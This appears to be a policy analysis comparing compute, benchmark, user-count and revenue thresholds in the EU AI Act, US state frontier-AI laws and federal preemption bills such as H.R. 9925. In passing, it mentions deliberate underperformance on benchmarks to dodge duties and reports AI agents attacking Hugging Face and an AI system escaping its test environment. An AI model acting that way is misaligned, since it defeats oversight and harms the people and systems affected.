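At the current growth rate, a developer that keeps pace with the frontier would first notify the Commission about 17 months later than under the present threshold. Providers of models between 10^25 and 10^26 would no longer have the four extra duties in Article 55, unless the Commission designated those models.

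Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would also exclude models that are trained more efficiently. If efficiency triples each year, matching a model that took 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 now takes 1/27 of the current EU threshold, and would take 1/270 of the higher one. DeepSeek's R1 used 40% of the current threshold, or 4% of the higher one. The Commission would have to search a much larger group of models for the few it should designate. It put the criteria for designation low on its list of work for 2026, and it does not appear to have used its power to designate.

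A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would not keep the number of covered models low for long either. If the trend has held, about 30 models already exceed it, more than the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues wanted to cover. If the largest runs have really reached 6 × 10^27 FLOP, a threshold at a tenth of that, six times the one they recommended, would suit their purpose better.

A compromise would keep 10^25 for notification and use a higher number for the full duties. The Commission would still learn early about large training runs, and smaller laboratories would not need to run every evaluation. This would probably take new legislation, because under the present Act one threshold triggers both the notification and the presumption of systemic risk, and the Commission can change the number but not separate the two.

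### Benchmarks, users and cost

Replacing or supplementing compute with another measure would correct some of these errors and introduce others.

| Proposal | As the largest training runs grow | As algorithms become more efficient | When officials can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single move to 10^26 FLOP | Covers fewer models at first, then more each year | Misses more capable models than 10^25 does | Before training |
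| Moving threshold for the top 10 to 20 models | Number covered stays steady | Misses efficient models | Before training, if officials know the size of the largest runs |
| Fixed benchmark score | Covers more models each year | Still covers efficient models | After training |
| Benchmark score relative to the best model | Number covered stays fairly steady | Covers efficient models near the frontier | After training |
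| Number of users | No direct effect | No direct effect | After release |
| Training cost | Covers more models each year | Misses efficient models | Before training |

A benchmark measures what a model can do, so a developer cannot avoid the duties just by using less compute to train it. A score relative to the best current model would fit the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities particularly well. But Erben and colleagues warn that results change with the wording of a question and the way a model reasons about it, and most benchmarks test only a narrow set of skills. A developer could also make its model do badly on the chosen test to avoid the duties. Europe also has no official standard for such measurements. According to the European Parliament's timeline, by October 2026 the Commission had not yet asked the standards bodies to write any for general-purpose models.

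Benchmarks are more useful for finding models that the compute threshold misses. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing each model's performance with its reported compute and investigating models that do unusually well for that amount. They propose this mainly to detect companies that understate their compute. The same comparison would also find models that honest developers trained with very efficient methods, which are the models the Commission needs to consider for designation. The Commission could start making these comparisons without a delegated act.

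The number of users is already one of the Annex XIII criteria for designation. Larger training runs and better algorithms don't weaken this test, and it is a sensible guide to harms that grow with use, such as manipulation or a fault that affects many businesses at once. But a single user is enough to cause harm if a model helps make a biological weapon, and a model that a company uses only internally has no registered business users. Nobody can count the users of a model whose weights anyone can download. If the number of users were the main test, it would cover popular but unremarkable chatbots and miss a dangerous new model on the day of its release.

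Erben and colleagues consider a test based on training cost feasible but see little advantage in it. They estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, half the $14 million calculated earlier from a price of $2 per chip-hour, so a cost figure depends heavily on its assumptions. They also expect computing prices to fall 1.35-fold a year. After three years, $7 million would buy about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold set at that cost would slowly allow more compute without anyone amending it. The largest training runs would grow 125-fold in that time, and developers with more efficient methods would find it even easier to stay below the threshold.

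## Federal preemption and the state thresholds

Congress has not passed a law that preempts, or displaces, the 10^26 thresholds in California, New York and Illinois. An executive order alone cannot preempt state law, so the Trump administration has also tried lawsuits, conditions on federal money and direct pressure on state legislators.

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state one. Congress can expressly bar states from regulating a subject. If it doesn't, a court can still find a state law "impliedly" preempted because a company cannot obey both laws or the state law obstructs Congress's purpose. That argument is hard to make against the three frontier laws while no federal statute tells AI developers what to disclose. A court can also strike down a state law on other constitutional grounds, such as free speech. Federal funding conditions leave the state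 law valid, and the legislature decides whether keeping it is worth the lost money.

### The 2025 moratorium and Executive Order 14365

Republicans in Congress first tried a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, attached to the 2025 budget reconciliation bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). California's SB 53 was still in the legislature at the time, and Governor Newsom signed it less than three months later.

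Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. He told the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the money from BEAD, a federal programme for extending broadband access (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The condition covers only "non-deployment" funds, which pay for things other than building networks.

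New York and Illinois both completed their frontier laws in the months after the order. Alan Butler, head of the privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued within days of the order that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws or ban states from regulating AI. He is right about the order itself, which can only direct federal officials. Whether the administration may add an AI condition to broadband grants is a separate dispute, because Congress controls federal spending and a president normally needs its permission to attach new conditions.

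### Lawsuits and the Federal Trade Commission

The Justice Department, which houses the task force, and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which covered AI in decisions such as hiring and lending and had no compute threshold. Colorado replaced the act before any court ruled, and Governor Jared Polis signed the new version on 14 May 2026. It relies mainly on notices to consumers, and EPIC complained that it drops important safety and testing requirements. The suits may have helped persuade Colorado to replace the act, but they produced no judgment that the administration could use against another state.

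The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, proposed a different theory. On 1 July 2026 it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's as impliedly preempted wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement explains how an agency reads the law, but it does not bind courts. The theory also fits the frontier laws poorly, since it is hard to see how publishing a safety framework would force a company to deceive its customers.

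At the end of November, the FTC statement was still a proposal. Broadband Breakfast also considered it uncertain whether the task force or the FTC would win a court ruling before Congress legislated. The Colorado cases therefore do not show how a court would treat SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315.

A challenger would probably do better attacking the disclosures these laws require than the 10^26 threshold. Legislatures often set numerical thresholds, and courts usually ask only whether they have a rational basis. An argument that California is regulating the whole country would face *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision that let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs even though most of the farms were in other states. A free speech argument would be stronger. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that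 made social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. Most of SB 53's basic transparency report is factual, such as a release date and supported languages. The risk assessments that large developers must summarise involve more judgment, so a company could argue that the state is forcing it to take a position on a disputed subject.

### The White House letter on Utah's bill

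The administration has had a clearer success against a proposed compute threshold in Utah. HB 286, sponsored by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have covered developers that train models above 10^26 operations and put its heaviest duties on those with at least $500 million in annual revenue. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". A House committee backed the bill unanimously, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

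Fiefia has since won a seat in the state Senate by beating an incumbent in the Republican primary. He told a conference in Washington on 1 December that he would reintroduce the bill in the coming session (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The letter had no legal force, but it worked in a state where the president's party controls the legislature. The same approach would be much less likely to work in California, New York or Illinois.

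### The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would block state laws on AI development for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), and formally establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing and standards body in the Commerce Department.

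The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office defines large frontier developers as those with more than $500 million in revenue, the same amount as in the three states. It lists "frontier model" and "frontier developer" among the draft's defined terms but gives no number of operations. The draft probably had a compute condition, because the later bill based on this part of the draft defines a frontier model by a threshold of 10^26 operations. Without such a condition, the revenue figure would cover thousands of companies that have never trained a model.

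Large frontier developers would have to publish a safety framework and hire an organisation licensed by CAISI to verify that they follow it and that it is adequate. The adequacy check goes further than Illinois's audits, which check only compliance. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

In return, the draft would preempt state and local laws that specifically target the development of AI models, but not general laws, court-made liability rules or laws on using AI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that this could displace all three state frontier laws. A state could try to save part of its law by arguing that a report due when a model is released regulates deployment, not development. A court could accept or reject that argument, because development and deployment overlap so much in practice.

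The House Democrats' commission on AI said, roughly, that the draft did not meet the enormity of the moment, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). The conservative Republican Chip Roy called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the three-year freeze, which they expected technology companies to use in court against state measures generally. Two trade groups, the Information Technology Industry Council and BSA, praised the draft's renewal of the law on sharing cybersecurity information, which is unrelated to frontier models, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

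### New size tests in the FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier-model part as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the states' threshold of 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, though one published version prints it as "10✖26", which literally means 260. The bill drops the $500 million revenue test and sets two higher tiers, each with a revenue test and a spending test.

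| | California, New York and Illinois | Great American AI Act draft | H.R. 9925 as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Over 10^26 | No number in the official summary | Over 10^26 |
| Large frontier developer | Over $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
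| Very large frontier developer | No such tier | No such tier in the summary | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
| Who can change the numbers | Legislature | Not in the summary | Legislature, or a Commerce official, who can only raise them |
| State laws displaced | None | Those that target AI model development | New duties on AI developers in three areas |
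| How long | | Three years | No end date |

AI spending includes development, training, security and evaluation. A training run at the threshold costs $139 million by the earlier calculation, so $1 billion would pay for about seven runs. In 2025, Anthropic suggested to California that a company should have to meet either a revenue test or a $1 billion yearly spending test. H.R. 9925 requires a company to meet both a revenue test and a spending test, and it counts three years of spending.

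The federal bill's tests sort companies differently from the state ones. A laboratory that earns $300 million a year and has spent $2 billion on AI over three years has only basic duties in California but would be a large frontier developer under the federal bill. An industrial group with $20 billion in yearly sales that has trained one frontier model and spent $600 million on AI would be a large frontier developer in California but have only basic duties under the federal bill. A research laboratory with billions from investors and no sales would have only basic duties under both.

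Companies would check their totals on the first day of every month, so a fast-growing developer could move into a higher category within weeks of crossing the threshold, instead of waiting until the next January as under the state laws. The definition of an affiliate appears to contain a drafting mistake. It covers control "through an intermediary" but omits direct control, so a parent company that owns its laboratory directly could argue that its revenue does not count.

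PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* says the bill would require very large frontier developers to be assessed by licensed independent verifiers at least every six months. The bill would also require broader incident reporting than the states do. It counts loss of control of a model or theft of its weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, so the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July would probably qualify. In a press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Erin Houchin, a Republican cosponsor, cited an AI system that had just escaped its developer's test environment as a reason for the bill.

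The Commerce secretary could also suspend the development or use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Such an order would normally cover any later model trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. A distilled model trained with a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations could therefore come under an emergency order, although it would not trigger the bill's ordinary duties.

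### A threshold that an official could only raise

H.R. 9925 would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. The official would have to review them at least every two years and publish the reasons for any decision. A change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. This is more flexible than the three state laws, but it would not let the official lower the thresholds.

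The criteria for using this power are written as if the Under Secretary could move the threshold either way. The Under Secretary must set it where it best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency triples each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to train at one review would take about 1.1 × 10^25 at the next, two years later. An Under Secretary who concluded that models trained with that much compute were dangerous could not lower the threshold below 10^26 to cover them, and could only ask Congress to change it.

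Raising the threshold would be comparatively easy to justify. At fivefold growth a year, the largest training runs become 25 times larger between reviews, and an official could cite the number of models covered as evidence that many pose no catastrophic risk. The Commission can raise or lower the EU threshold, which better suits a period when both trends matter.

### Which state duties H.R. 9925 would displace

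Section 9 bars states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that places "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosure about catastrophic risk;
- third-party auditing and verification;
- incident reporting.

These are the main duties in the three frontier laws. Whistleblower protection is not on the list, so California's and Illinois's rules on it would probably survive. States would also keep general laws that do not target AI developers, rules for people who use AI, protections for minors and control over their own purchasing.

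The bill does not define "new." A state could argue that SB 53's obligations are not new because they have applied since January 2026. A developer could reply that "new" means any obligation beyond the federal ones, and that Congress is unlikely to write a national standard and leave existing state laws in place. The developer's reading fits the bill's purpose better, but the state's reading is at least as natural, and a court would have to decide.

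Section 9 has no compute threshold, so it protects developers of AI models of any size, while the federal duties begin at 10^26 operations. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25 to cover more efficient models, the new duties would fall within the barred areas even though no federal duty applied to those models. If the Under Secretary raised the federal threshold to 10^27, a developer whose largest model used 3 × 10^26 operations would lose its federal duties and might not regain any state ones. As introduced, the bill contains no exception for stricter state rules, although PolicyRisk describes it as a national floor.

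### The November rewrite and the new Congress

The House referred H.R. 9925 to two committees on the day of its introduction, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and neither appears to have voted on it. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a different version with "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Her version would also add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help to build their successors. She has not released the full text.

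A federal floor would largely protect the state thresholds, but someone would have to decide which laws are more protective. Deadlines for incident reports are easy to compare. If the rewrite kept the June draft's 15 days, New York's and Illinois's 72-hour deadlines would survive and California's 15-day deadline would add nothing. The size tests are harder to rank because, in the example above, the state test covers the industrial group and the federal tests cover the laboratory. A court could reach different answers depending on whether it compared the laws duty by duty or as a whole.

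H.R. 9925 expires with the current Congress in early January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Both majorities are short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and the Senate majority is also short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), rules on frontier models have support in both parties, but the scope and timing of any law are uncertain under a divided government.

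The main industry group in this debate, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), wants one standard that companies can follow in every state. Its economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly from higher tax revenue as companies adopt AI faster. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions and concerns state AI laws in general, of which the group counted 131 enacted in 2025. It provides little evidence about the three frontier laws, which affect very few companies and share most of their definitions. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, told the December conference that preemption was a means to a harmonised national approach, not a goal in itself.

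Fiefia accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but wants states to keep authority over subjects such as child safety, deepfakes and fraud. Keith reports that Fiefia also objected to a three-year ban on state laws in the "Frontier AI Act". The three-year limit comes from the June draft. H.R. 9925 as introduced has no end date, so it should concern him more. Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve any direct conflicts.

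### The voluntary accord of September 2026

Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on 29 September 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Press accounts mention no compute, revenue or spending threshold, and one is hardly necessary because the accord applies to the companies that signed it. The accord is not legally enforceable and cannot preempt state law.

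A list of signatories avoids disputes about how to count operations. But it leaves out any developer that has not signed, such as a new or foreign laboratory, and a signatory can leave without breaking a law. The accord lets the White House ask for audits while still opposing state laws that require them.

### How far Congress is following the states

The compute threshold has moved between levels of government more easily than any other part of these laws. Biden's 2023 order set it at 10^26 operations, and it survived in state law after Trump revoked the order. Utah's bill used the same figure, as does H.R. 9925, a bill in Congress with a Republican lead sponsor. H.R. 9925 also adopts the states' definition of a foundation model and their casualty and damage figures for catastrophic risk.

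Legislators agree less on the $500 million revenue threshold than on the 10^26 compute threshold. The $500 million figure appeared in the June draft, but within seven weeks it was replaced by a lower revenue threshold and a spending test that better identifies companies building large models. Legislators are still experimenting with how to measure a developer's size, but they copy 10^26 with little sign that they have tested it against newer models. A common compute threshold makes compliance easier, but its wide adoption isn't evidence that it separates dangerous models from safe ones.

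Federal adoption would also affect later state decisions, because California must consider federal definitions in its yearly review. If Congress passed H.R. 9925 and an official then raised the threshold to 10^27, California's Department of Technology would have to consider recommending the same increase for the state, even if a federal floor left California free to stay at 10^26.
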